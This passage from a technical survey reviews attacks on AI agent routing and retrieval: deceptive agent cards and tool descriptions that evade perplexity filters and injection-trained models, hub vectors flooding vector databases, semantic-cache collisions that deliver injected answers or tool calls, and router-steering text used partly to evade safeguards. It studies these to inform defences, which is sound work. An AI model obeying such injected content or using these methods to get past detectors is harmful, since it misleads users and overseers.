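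The card in this demonstration could do harm even if an honest agent got the task, because instructions in a description can affect what a model does with its other tools once the model has read them. For this kind of attack, the formula becomes P(retrieved) × P(model obeys, given retrieved). Instructions can also spread through the messages that agents send each other.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of attack on official A2A sample applications for travel, healthcare and finance, and several of the attacks succeeded every time. In its card spoofing test, an agent has to pick the genuine card from a set of one genuine card and ten fakes, and any other choice counts as a success for the attacker. An agent that chose at random would fail 91% of the time, so even a very high success rate on this test would be weak evidence that the fakes were deceptive.

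Malicious cards seem rare so far, though there are few cards of any kind. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid A2A cards. Two annotators labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included a request that models recommend it first. The annotators judged only the text, so nobody knows whether the request won the agent any work.

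### Training models to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign are defenses meant to make the model itself resistant to injection. StruQ splits the input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. SecAlign trains the model on inputs that contain injections. Each input is paired with a good answer that ignores the injection and a bad answer that obeys it, so that the model learns to prefer the good answers.

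Shi, Yuan and colleagues used the two models fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign as final selectors. ToolHijacker's language-model version succeeded 99.71% of the time on MetaTool and 92.71% on ToolBench under StruQ, and 96.71% and 90.43% under SecAlign. The researchers also repeated the selection prompt's instructions after the tool descriptions, a common precaution that didn't stop the attack either.

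The ToolHijacker paper explains the failure by saying its descriptions contain no obvious instructions. But Dai and colleagues generated entries with the same method and found strong imperative phrases in them. They also asked people to rank six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). ToolHijacker's description had an average rank of 2.68, compared with 4.03 for the honest one.

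A more likely explanation is that a final selector can't ignore the descriptions because it has to compare them. StruQ and SecAlign train a model not to let untrusted text change its task. ToolHijacker doesn't change the task, and the model still chooses a tool for the user's request. The attacker's text only biases that choice, and it sits in the descriptions the model is supposed to use to make it.

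Known-answer detection missed every ToolHijacker entry, probably for a similar reason. It places a short test instruction before the suspect text and checks whether a model still carries out that instruction. If the model does something else, the text probably contains a competing instruction.

### Why fluent text passes a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter looks for unnatural wording. A language model reads the text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

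perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of odd characters or unrelated words get much lower probabilities, which raises the perplexity. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Shi, Yuan and colleagues used 100 clean descriptions to set the threshold so that the filter would wrongly flag about 1% of legitimate descriptions.

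A perplexity score for a long text can miss a short run of gibberish. To avoid this, windowed perplexity detection scores short stretches separately and flags the entry if any score is too high. Suppose 45 tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and five gibberish tokens in a row each have a probability of 1/2,000. The perplexity of the whole text is only 32, but a five-token window covering the gibberish would score 2,000.

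Neither version of the perplexity filter can catch a false claim written in fluent language. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and "translates invoices into French" is just as predictable on the card of an agent that can't translate. Language models write whole sentences that read normally, so their text is harder to catch than gradient-tuned text, where replacing individual tokens can make sentences read oddly.

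The measured results fit this explanation. On MetaTool, the windowed filter missed six of the seven entries written by a language model (85.71%) and four of the seven gradient-tuned ones (57.14%), and flagged none of the 199 honest entries. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate for entries written by a language model could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. On ToolBench, the filter missed all seven entries written by a language model and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones, or about 290 tools.

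### Having a language model check the cards

A detector built on a language model can assess a description's meaning, which a perplexity filter can't do. Dai and colleagues found that one such detector flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions, while four scanners designed for MCP tools each flagged at most 8.5%. The language-model detector flagged none of the descriptions from their own attack, and the other four flagged at most 4.25%, so a detector that works well against one attack can be nearly useless against another.

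SECCARD, the system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built for A2A cards, has three parts. The first checks that the card has the fields A2A requires. The second applies fixed rules to detect problems such as invisible characters, suspicious web addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. The third is a language model that labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so instructions in a card might make it mislabel the card but couldn't make it send data anywhere.

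The test of the judge used 60 real, benign cards, with ten kinds of manipulation inserted into each. A manipulation counted as caught if the judge rated it at least as severe as its label. The table shows the results for two of these kinds and the false alarms on the 282 benign cards from the internet.

| Judge | Hidden instructions caught | Promotional claims caught | Benign cards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
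| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 75% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98% | 52% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 97% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 52% | 23% | 14.9% |

Most of the judges detected hidden instructions easily but had much more difficulty with promotional claims, which were very effective in Wang and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.5 was the exception. It caught 97% of cases across all ten manipulations and raised one false alarm among the 60 unaltered cards. On the real cards, it flagged 25 of the 28 that annotators had called suspicious or malicious, along with 14 benign ones. If malicious cards are as rare as the survey suggests, most alarms from even the best judge will be for harmless cards.

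These tests measured whether the judge recognised manipulated text, not whether the text would have fooled a router. They also did not include an attacker who tuned cards against SECCARD. A registry would have to repeat the check after every change, because the owner of an MCP tool can alter it without notifying its users, as Dai and colleagues note.

### Isolating descriptions from one another

Shi, Wang and colleagues propose Tool-Guard, a defence against descriptions that affect how a model uses other tools, as in the hotel demonstration. They designed it on the assumption that some of these descriptions will get past any filter.

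The model first plans with all the tool descriptions in its context. Before each tool call runs, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps taken so far, and whether its details, such as a payee's account number, come from the user or from earlier tool outputs. This checker is never given the tool descriptions, so instructions in them can't reach it directly.

If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the called tool to a separate list. That tool may be harmless, such as a payment tool that the model called because of an instruction in another tool's description. The model then replans the step twice, once with each list, and Tool-Guard uses whichever plan produces a usable call. The payment tool stays available for real payments, but the other tool's poisoned description is no longer in the model's input when it plans how to use the payment tool.

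Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that the agents rarely used. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 10 tasks without a defence and in none with Tool-Guard. The strongest adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded in 15 tasks without Tool-Guard and in two with it. With Tool-Guard, average attack success rates over five runs stayed below 2% for the three models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

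The separate lists mainly keep the agent useful. GPT-4o completed 72% of ordinary tasks with the full system, but only 56% with a version that just blocked suspicious calls. In tests with GPT-4o mini and no attack, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and tasks took about 3.7 times as long.

Tool-Guard would probably do little against a malicious entry that the model selects for the user's own task. If a user asks for an invoice to be translated and the model calls a fake translation tool, the call fits the request and the invoice comes from the user, so both checks pass.

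## Vectors that are close to many requests

A false card or a hidden instruction usually wins one kind of work, such as translation. An entry can also win work because its vector is a hub, meaning that it lies close to many unrelated requests. Hubs occur in ordinary collections without any attacker. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper on software for measuring them, lists odd music recommendations among their effects. The opposite is an antihub, a vector that is never among the nearest neighbours of any other. If an agent's card had an antihub as its vector, a similarity search would send the agent little or no work, however good the agent was.

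The usual measure of how often a vector is a near neighbour is its k-occurrence. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) defines this as the number of times the vector appears among the k nearest neighbours of the points in a collection. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k. If a few vectors, called hubs, have a k-occurrence far above k, others must be below it.

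### Why a centre attracts neighbours

Take points with d independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The difference between a point x and the mean μ has variance 1 in each coordinate. The difference between two independent points x and y has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Adding up the coordinates gives the expected squared distances:

E|x − μ|² = d

E|x − y|² = 2d

A typical point is therefore about 1.4 times as far from another point as from the centre. In two or three dimensions, distances vary so much that most points still have some neighbour closer than the centre. In high dimensions, distances vary little relative to their size. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25 and none was below 20. The distance to the centre would be only about √300 = 17.3, less than any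 of those distances.

The centre is normally empty, since every point is about 17.3 away from it. Natural hubs are the points that lie slightly nearer to it than the rest, a tendency that *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls spatial centrality. An attacker who can put a vector at the centre gets a much stronger hub than any that arises by chance.

Adding points slowly weakens the effect, because each new point might land close to an existing one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, prove that the number of dimensions needed to keep the centre closest grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points. By their exact condition, about 510 dimensions of equal variance are enough to give one particular point among a million a 99% chance of being closer to the centre than to any other point. Dimensions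 in which the data barely vary contribute less to the effect.

### Unit-length vectors and topics

Text embeddings differ from this model in two ways. First, routers usually scale them to length 1. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, their mean would be close to zero and no direction would be central. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* found that scaling nearly removed hubs in simulated data. The skewness of the k-occurrences, which is high when a few vectors have very large counts, fell from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest dimension tested.

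Real embeddings tend to bunch into a cone, a property called anisotropy, so their mean has a clear direction. If the stored embeddings are unit vectors and their mean has length m, a vector in the direction of the mean has an average cosine similarity of m with them. Two stored vectors have an average similarity of only about m². With m = 0.6, these averages are 0.6 and 0.36, a gap of 0.24. Li and colleagues measured gaps of 0.23 to 0.24 for three common embedding models.

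That gap is between averages, but a search returns the nearest entries. In the invoice example, the translator scored 0.96, so a central vector with a similarity of 0.6 would rank below it. A central vector ranks first when no legitimate entry is a close match. In Li and colleagues' tests, malicious vectors took fewer places in the results when a query had legitimate documents nearby, but they still took a significant share in the densest regions.

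The second difference is that texts fall into topics. The centre of a whole collection may lie between topics and be close to none of them, but each topic has its own centre. Li and colleagues tested this on embeddings of documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The global centre lost its advantage as the collection grew from 100 to 100,000 vectors. When they divided the vectors into groups of about 100, the centre of a group was closer than any stored vector in more than 74% of cases by cosine similarity, whatever the size of the collection.

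### One image for 21,000 captions

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured how many more queries retrieve a deliberate hub than a natural one. They used models that place images and text in the same embedding space, so that a caption can retrieve a matching photograph. They ran 25,000 captions as queries against a collection of 5,000 photographs. The attacker knew the embedding model, had 100 sample captions and could add one image. To create the hub, they slightly altered the pixels of an ordinary image to move its embedding towards the average of the sample captions' embeddings.

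With the model ImageBind, the altered image ranked first for an average of 21,136 of the 25,000 captions over 100 repetitions. The natural hub that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions. The share of captions for which a correct photograph ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. But the share with a correct photograph in the top ten barely changed, from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub takes up only one of the ten places. A router that always used the first result would have failed on most requests, but a final selector that read the top ten would still have had a correct result almost as often as before.

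This result does not carry over directly to agent cards, partly because images can be altered more finely than text. An attacker can change thousands of pixel values slightly, and a viewer will still see the same picture. With text, the attacker has to change at least a whole token at a time, so the embedding moves in jumps, and the altered text may be gibberish.

Images and captions also occupy different regions of the shared space. A photograph and its own caption had an average similarity of only 0.31, while the altered image averaged 0.39 with all the captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than the right photograph was. When the queries were also images, the altered image ranked first for only 4–20% of them, depending on the model, in a collection of just 200. Agent routing compares text with text, so it lacks the gap between images and captions that made the main attack strong.

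The attack's success also depended on knowledge of the target model. When Zhang and colleagues built the image using other models, it still ranked first for about 76% of captions if one of those models was closely related to the target, but for 0.2% or less if none was.

### The Black-Hole attack

Li and colleagues wrote malicious vectors straight into the database, without first finding images or text that would produce them. They called this the Black-Hole attack, after the empty region around a centre. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask. When malicious vectors made up about 1% of the database and sat at a single global centre, they filled roughly 30% of the places in top-10 results. Spreading the same share over the centres of many clusters raised that to roughly 80%.

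The 80% figure is the upper end. With exact search, the share ranged from 30% on the web-search collection MS MARCO to 77% on HotpotQA, and it also depended on the embedding model. The proportion of queries that returned at least one malicious vector ranged from 46% to 94.4%. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, so an attacker would have to add about 88,000 vectors to reach a share of 1%.

Li and colleagues tried four levels of access.

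| What the attacker can read | Share of top-10 places taken |
|---|---|
| All stored vectors | 30–77% |
| A tenth of the stored vectors | 19–62% |
| No stored vectors, but the same embedding model and public collections of questions | Over 30% on 10 of 14 datasets |
| A public dataset of ready-made embeddings, which the victim later downloads | 71–76% |

The third attacker sometimes did better than the first, reaching 98% on one dataset. Questions tend to have different embeddings from the documents that answer them, so centres computed from public questions can be closer to users' questions than centres computed from the stored documents. The attack was weak on the four datasets where questions and documents had similar embeddings. In an agent registry, the sample queries that the ARD draft allows in each entry might narrow the gap between the embeddings of requests and entries, but nobody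 has tested this.

All four attackers can write vectors, even the one who cannot read any. An agent that can only write its card can do neither, because the registry computes the embedding from the text. The Black-Hole results therefore don't apply to such a registry unless an intruder gets into its database. They are more relevant to designs where agents supply their own embeddings, such as Yan and colleagues' gateway and *Semantic Potential Field Routing*. In the invoice example, averaging the three agents' vectors and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0.75, 0.66). That vector would score 0.98 for the invoice request and rank above the translator, although it represents no particular skill.

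Li and colleagues point out that re-embedding a whole collection with a new model removes the malicious vectors, but they consider this too resource-intensive to do often. Re-embedding 10,000 agent cards, however, would take under five minutes at 26 milliseconds per document, the time another team measured on a laptop.

### Hubs made of text

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) examines how close an attacker can get to a chosen point in embedding space with text alone. The attacker adds passages to MS MARCO and can't read the rest of the collection, but has full access to the embedding model and a sample of queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine models and counted an attack as successful when a malicious passage reached the top ten results for a query outside the sample.

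Success depended most on how wide a range of queries the attack targeted. Against queries on all subjects, one passage never reached the top ten, and 100 passages did so for 5–20% of queries with most models. Against queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the queries with six of the nine models. A passage aimed at one known query always ranked first.

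Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well the attack would work if the attacker could use ideal vectors directly, without finding text to produce them. In the single-subject test, the real passages achieved most of what the ideal vectors did, so having to write text was a fairly small obstacle, at least for an attacker who can run the model. The difference in results between Zhang and colleagues' single image and a single passage probably also reflects the size of the collections, since the passage had 8.8 million competitors and the image only 5,000.

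Models with more anisotropic embeddings tended to be easier to attack, as did models that rank by dot product instead of cosine similarity. Under a dot product, doubling a vector's length doubles its positive scores, so an entry can rank higher if its vector is longer, not only if it points in the right direction. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes the advantage of length.

None of these studies tested a registry of agents. The closest, *ToolFlood*, added text descriptions of false tools to a catalogue of 11,759 tools. It used many false entries that together covered the target requests, instead of one hub. An average of 145 false entries, equal to 1.2% of the catalogue, took all of the top five places for 91% of held-out requests, which left the final selector no legitimate tool to choose. But the requests all came from ten kinds of task for which the attacker already had examples,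 and 200 false entries not aimed at those tasks never filled the top five.

A separate test used 100 false entries, all from one publisher. Limiting each publisher to two places in the top five reduced complete takeovers from 89% to zero, but the final selector still chose a false tool for 41% of requests, compared with 85% without the limit. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit, so it depends on publisher identities being hard to fake.

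### Correcting the scores of hubs

One defence lowers the score of any entry that is similar to everything. Querybank normalisation, which Zhang and colleagues tested, keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which entries they retrieve. When one of those entries comes top for a new request, the system replaces its similarity s with

corrected score = exp(βs) / (exp(βb₁) + … + exp(βb_K))

where b₁ to b_K are the entry's similarities to the K bank queries it matches best, and β sets the strength of the correction.

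Suppose β = 10 and K = 3. A hub has a similarity of 0.45 with the request and 0.40 with each of its three bank queries, so its corrected score is about 0.55. An honest specialist has a similarity of 0.40 with the request but only 0.10 with each of its bank queries, so its corrected score is about 6.7. The specialist now ranks first, although its similarity with the request is lower.

This method worked well against hubs aimed at all subjects. The share of captions for which the altered image ranked first fell from 85.1% to zero, and correct photographs ranked first slightly more often than before the attack. The altered image still ranked in the top ten for 12% of captions, or 45% with a faster version of the method.

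The correction did little against hubs confined to one topic. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar captions and built a separate hub for each group. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their group without the correction and for 95.3% with it. According to them, the correction has little effect because the captions that such a hub targets differ too much from the typical queries in the bank. The bank's data also need updating whenever someone adds an entry. If the system updates them only periodically, a new hub escapes correction until the next update.

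Li and colleagues tested three other corrections against the Black-Hole attack, using one embedding model and three datasets. Recall here is the share of correct results that the search still returned.

| Correction | Top-10 places taken by malicious vectors | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring, then scaling to length 1 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

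Centring subtracts the mean from every vector, so a vector at the global centre loses its advantage. It was the best compromise of the three, but a search that misses a quarter or more of the right results would itself send many tasks to the wrong agent.

### Scanning an index for hubs

A scanner looks for entries to remove and does not change the scores. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool, developed largely at Cisco, that runs thousands of sample searches and records how often each entry appears in the results and how highly it ranks. The tool compares each entry with the median because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean. It also checks whether an entry appears in results for many topics and whether it still appears after small random changes to the queries. Each entry's suspicion score is a weighted sum of these signals.

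The tests used collections of about 5,000 items with five or ten planted hubs. In the two image collections, the ten most suspicious items included nine of the ten hubs, and the top 20 included all of them. The attack did not take the scanner into account, and Habler and colleagues list attackers who adapt to it as a limitation.

Hubs confined to one topic caused trouble again. In one test, 15 harmless hubs with broad appeal competed with ten malicious single-topic hubs for ten places on the review list. The harmless hubs took every place, so the scan found none of the malicious ones. When Habler and colleagues scanned with queries from the target topic only, they found all ten. A defender who doesn't know which topic is under attack would have to scan every topic and review more alerts. (Even an ordinary review list gets long in a large registry, since 0.1% of a million entries is 1,000.)

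A scan also depends on its sample searches resembling real requests. Li and colleagues built a simpler scanner that uses some of the stored vectors as queries and removes any entry that turns up more than twice as often as the median retrieved entry. On HotpotQA, it cut malicious vectors' share of top-10 places from 77% to 7% when those vectors were computed from the stored documents, but only from 93% to 92% when they were computed from public questions. The scanner searched with document vectors, while the malicious vectors computed from questions were close to where other questions tend to be. An agent registry would do better to scan with a sample of the requests it has received.

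### Testing entries before admission

A hub added between scans stays active until the next one. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) instead test each entry before the search can return it. For each of a set of sentinel queries, they store the similarity between the query and its k-th nearest entry. A new entry with a higher similarity to the query would enter its top k. The entry's hub score is the share of sentinel queries for which this happens, and they quarantine the entry for review if its score is too high.

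If the invoice request were a sentinel and k were 2, a new card would have to beat the accountant's 0.80 to count as a hit. A card scoring 0.97 would have one hit, which is no cause for suspicion. A card that also beat the second-best entry for weather, law and cookery requests would accumulate hits quickly.

The main test used 100,000 documents, 5,571 sentinels and k = 10. An average document would appear in the top ten of about 0.56 sentinels, and the gate quarantined documents that reached the top ten of about four. At that setting, it caught every malicious vector aimed at all subjects, and every one aimed at a single topic in the main version of that attack. It caught 91% of hubs made from real text, averaged over five runs that ranged from 79% to 100%. It wrongly held back about 1% of ordinary documents and added about 3% to each document's processing time. The threshold would need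 resetting for a small registry, because with 1,000 agents and the same sentinels, the average card would be in the top ten of 56 sentinels.

The gate cannot distinguish malicious hubs from natural ones, and it flagged 86% of the natural hubs in the test. For agents this could be a serious drawback, because a useful general-purpose planner may well be a natural hub. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking where such entries come from.

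They also found that a separate threshold for each topic did not help, which seems to contradict Habler and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two systems raise alarms differently. Habler and colleagues' scanner had a review list of fixed length, which harmless hubs could fill. The gate has no such limit, so one flagged entry does not displace another. Anisotropy also helps the gate, because moving a vector towards one topic usually moves it towards the common direction of all topics. In the main test, a hub that reached the top ten for 59% of its target topic also reached it for about 7% of all sentinels, far above the threshold.

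This protection weakens when a topic is tightly grouped, distinct from the rest and covered by few sentinels. Pathak and Sharma found that in a set of COVID-19 research papers with only 50 queries, a hub could get past both the single threshold and the per-topic ones. Detection of single-topic hubs fell to 58% with one of the five embedding models they tried. A registry may have many narrow specialities with few past requests. The best honest agent in such a speciality should also be close to nearly every request there, so a high hit count would not distinguish it from a malicious one.

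## Crafted requests that match the wrong entry or model

An attacker who can't change the stored entries can still change their similarity scores by rewording the request. Most of the research concerns caches that reuse a language model's old answers and routers that choose between a cheap model and an expensive one.

### Semantic caches

Running a language model costs money, and users often ask for the same thing in different words. A semantic cache avoids some of this repeated work by storing the embedding of each request with the model's answer. The cache embeds each new request and compares it with the stored embeddings. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. Otherwise, the model answers, and the cache stores the new pair.

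Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the request "Put this invoice into French" again has the vector (0.6, 0.8). If an earlier request to put the same invoice into Spanish has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.96 and the user gets the invoice in Spanish. A match like this, between texts that differ in meaning but have close vectors, is called a collision. A threshold of 0.97 would prevent it, but the cache would then miss some harmless rewordings.

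Unlike a router, a cache stores the requests it handles, so an attacker can add an entry just by asking a question.

### Embeddings as hashes

An ordinary cache avoids collisions by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns text of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Two requests match only if their hashes are identical. A good hash function has the avalanche effect: a small change to the input changes much of the output unpredictably. Under a strict version of this property, flipping one input bit gives every output bit a 50% chance of flipping, so about 128 of the 256 bits would change. An attacker who alters a word therefore can't tell whether the new hash is any closer to the one they want.

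An embedding model has to do the opposite. A small change in wording should barely move the vector, or the cache would miss rewordings. An attacker can therefore approach a target gradually. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, call the embeddings in a semantic cache "fuzzy hashes" and argue that the property that makes the cache useful also makes it open to collisions. They prove a lower limit on its errors:

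share of wrong hits ≥ 1 − P(reuse is correct) / P(hit)

P(hit) is the chance that a request matches a given cached entry, and P(reuse is correct) is the chance that the entry's answer would suit the request. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.4. Of 100 requests, 50 hit, but the entry's answer suits at most 40 of those, so at least 10 hits, or 20%, are wrong. If a looser threshold raised the number of hits to 80, at least half would be wrong.

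The bound is uninformative when P(reuse is correct) is at least as large as P(hit). If both are 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so the cache could err always or never. The bound also covers errors in general rather than attacks, and it doesn't limit how hard it is to find colliding requests, so the evidence that attackers can exploit collisions comes from experiments.

### Hijacked answers and tool calls

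In the main experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker picks a question that another user might ask, then writes a request that contains malicious instructions but has an embedding similar to the question's. The cache stores the model's answer to this request and returns it to the user who later asks the question. The attacker can send requests and observe the answers and response times, but can't see the embedding model or the threshold.

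The test used 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with Qwen3-8B as the language model. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, returned the attacker's entry for 86.9% of questions. A cache that reuses the model's intermediate calculations instead of its finished answers did so for 85.8%. A simpler search for colliding requests succeeded for only about 35%. The answers showed the injected behaviour for 81.1% and 83.0% of questions with the two caches, respectively. The researchers attributed these slightly lower rates to the model's own safeguards.

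Commercial services were also vulnerable, with hit rates of 80.6% on AWS and 88.3% on Microsoft Azure. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a similar attack works on all three major public clouds. They found existing defences against adversarial prompts ineffective, and their own defence helped but did not solve the problem.

These rates assume that the attacker prepared for the exact question the user asked. Different phrasing would produce a different vector, so the hit rate would probably be lower. The attacker may also have to ask before any honest user asks the same question. Otherwise, the cache would already hold an entry with a similarity of 1, and a cache that returns the closest match would return that entry instead of the attacker's.

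Crafted requests still work, though less often, when the attacker doesn't know the cache's embedding model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues got a hit rate of 92–94% when they tuned requests on the cache's own embedding model, and 50–87% when they used a different one. Among the different models, the rate was highest when the two had similar designs and training.

Agents can cache tool calls as well as answers. A hit then returns a stored call and its result, so the agent neither plans the step nor runs the tool. In a test based on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, 90.6% of crafted requests retrieved the stored call that the attacker had chosen. The agent's share of correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and its share of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. The 90.6% hit rate is not directly comparable to the 86.9% for hijacked answers, because the paper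 defines it as how often a crafted request retrieved an existing entry, not how often an ordinary user's question did.

The researchers also staged one case with a financial agent. A user asked about market news, the cache returned an entry the attacker had planted, and the agent sold shares from the user's account.

One remedy is to give each user a separate cache. Attackers can then affect only their own answers, but much of the saving is lost because users no longer benefit from each other's questions. Another remedy is salting, which adds secret text to every request before the cache embeds it. This lowered hit rates by only 8–21 percentage points. Many collisions survive because salted embeddings must still place similar requests close together. Salting works well for passwords because the cryptographic hash of a salted password has no visible relation to the hash of the unsalted one.

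### Comparing answers as well as requests

An attacker controls every word of a request but has less control over the model's answer. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, use this difference to detect collisions. Their cache works in four steps:

1. It looks for a stored request similar to the new one. If there is none, the model answers as usual.
2. If there is one, a small, fast model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new request.
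3. The cache compares the embedding of this opening with that of the cached answer's opening.
4. If the openings are similar, the cache returns the stored answer. If not, the main model writes a full answer, keeping any part of the new opening that it accepts.

Suppose a user asks how to reset a password, and the best match in the cache is an attacker's entry that sends users to a fraudulent website. The opening of a newly generated answer would probably mention the account settings, so it would differ from the opening of the attacker's answer, and the cache would not return the attacker's answer.

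The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that rests on two assumptions. The malicious answer must differ clearly in meaning from the genuine one, and the difference must already show in the opening. Let d be the distance between two embeddings, and let δ be a distance beyond which two texts match with a probability of at most p. The genuine answer is y and the malicious one is z. Their first k tokens are y_k and z_k, and the shorter answer has n tokens. The assumptions are then

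d(y, z) > δ / C

d(y_k, z_k) > ε^(n − k) × d(y, z)

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The factor ε^(n − k) allows the openings to be more alike than the full answers, and it approaches 1 as the opening gets longer. Once k is large enough for the factor to be at least C, the two inequalities together give d(y_k, z_k) > δ. The openings then match with a probability of at most p, so the cache detects the attack with a probability of at least 1 − p. If p were 0.05, it would detect at least 95% of such attacks.

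Liang and colleagues checked both assumptions. In their main test, more than 95% of malicious answers were far enough from the genuine ones. For answers longer than 20 tokens, the openings were on average about as far apart as the full texts. They also found no matches among 500 random pairs of questions, which suggests that p is below 1%.

They then tested the cache against the attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and three attacks by Wu, Wang and colleagues. The attack hit rate in the table covers only crafted requests that had already made the model produce the malicious answer. Benign use is the share of 500 reworded questions for which the cache still reused an earlier answer.

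| Defence | Attack hit rate, first attack | Attack hit rate, other three | Benign use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91–97% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 65% | 87–97% | 95% |
| Perplexity of request and answer together | 52% | 41–72% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 1% | 44–87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 1–14% | 93% |

LaCache's attack hit rate was near zero, as claimed, except for one attack that reached 14%. The malicious answers in that attack began more like the genuine ones. The claim that LaCache keeps over 90% of benign use depends on the embedding model. With a smaller model, it reused answers for 85–86% of the reworded questions, compared with 95% for an undefended cache.

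The researchers also tried two adaptive attacks designed to pass both comparisons. One succeeded in none of 200 attempts and the other in four. But when the malicious part of an answer came after the opening, 34 attempts (17%) succeeded, because the second assumption no longer held. In 29 of those cases the genuine answer came first, and the malicious text often contradicted it. An agent that acts on everything in an answer might miss a contradiction that a careful reader could notice.

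The guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. An answer with one wrong digit in an account number would have nearly the same embedding as the correct answer, so the first assumption would fail. The tests used questions with text answers, so it's unknown how well the method would protect cached tool calls, where one wrong digit can matter a great deal.

Writing the openings takes some computing power, but the researchers estimate that LaCache still saves 73–97% as much computing as an ordinary cache does, depending on how often requests match and how long the answers are.

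### Routers that choose between models

A model router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. It typically estimates the probability that the expensive model would give the better answer, and uses that model if the estimate reaches a threshold. An attacker can add text to a request to raise the estimate, to get the better model at the lower price or to run up the operator's costs.

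Most of the studies test the same four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project. The similarity router compares the request's embedding with those of past requests, for which people have voted on which model answered better, and gives more weight to votes on similar requests. The other three are trained on such data in advance. The matrix factorisation router learns a vector for each model and scores it against the request's embedding. The remaining two are classifiers, one built on the small language model BERT and the other on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

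*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of how easily such routers can be misled. The researchers set each router to send roughly half of all requests to the expensive model and gave the attacker full knowledge of the router. For each router, they generated ten short texts and added each one to every test request. The table gives the share of requests originally routed to the cheap model that went to the expensive one after a text was added.

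| Test requests | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 open-ended questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 multiple-choice questions | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| 100 school maths problems | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

One text could therefore redirect most requests, regardless of their content. Telling the router to treat a request as difficult did not work well, probably because these routers score text instead of following instructions. The added text did little harm to the answers. On the maths problems, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because more problems reached the better model.

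Shafran and colleagues also tried the texts on commercial routers without knowing how those routers worked. At Unify, the texts redirected 79–91% of the requests bound for the cheap model and raised the total cost about 1.7 times. At NotDiamond, they redirected only 15–21%, but that router already sent 82% of unaltered requests to the expensive model. At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 texts moved every request from a Llama model to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, while the others had no effect. These tests date from around the end of 2024, and the services may have changed since. In *Route to Rome Attack* (2026), Tang, Yan and colleagues increased the use of expensive models on several open-source and commercial routers, again without inside knowledge.

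An attacker can also steer requests to the weaker model, to get worse answers or to avoid the stronger model's safeguards. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 250 harmful requests through the four routers. With the matrix factorisation router, altering the requests raised the share that received a harmful answer from 43% to 73%.

### Trained routers and similarity routers

*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trained routers are easier to mislead than plain similarity routers. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) repeats this and infers that robustness depends on the choice of architecture. Other studies don't support such a general conclusion.

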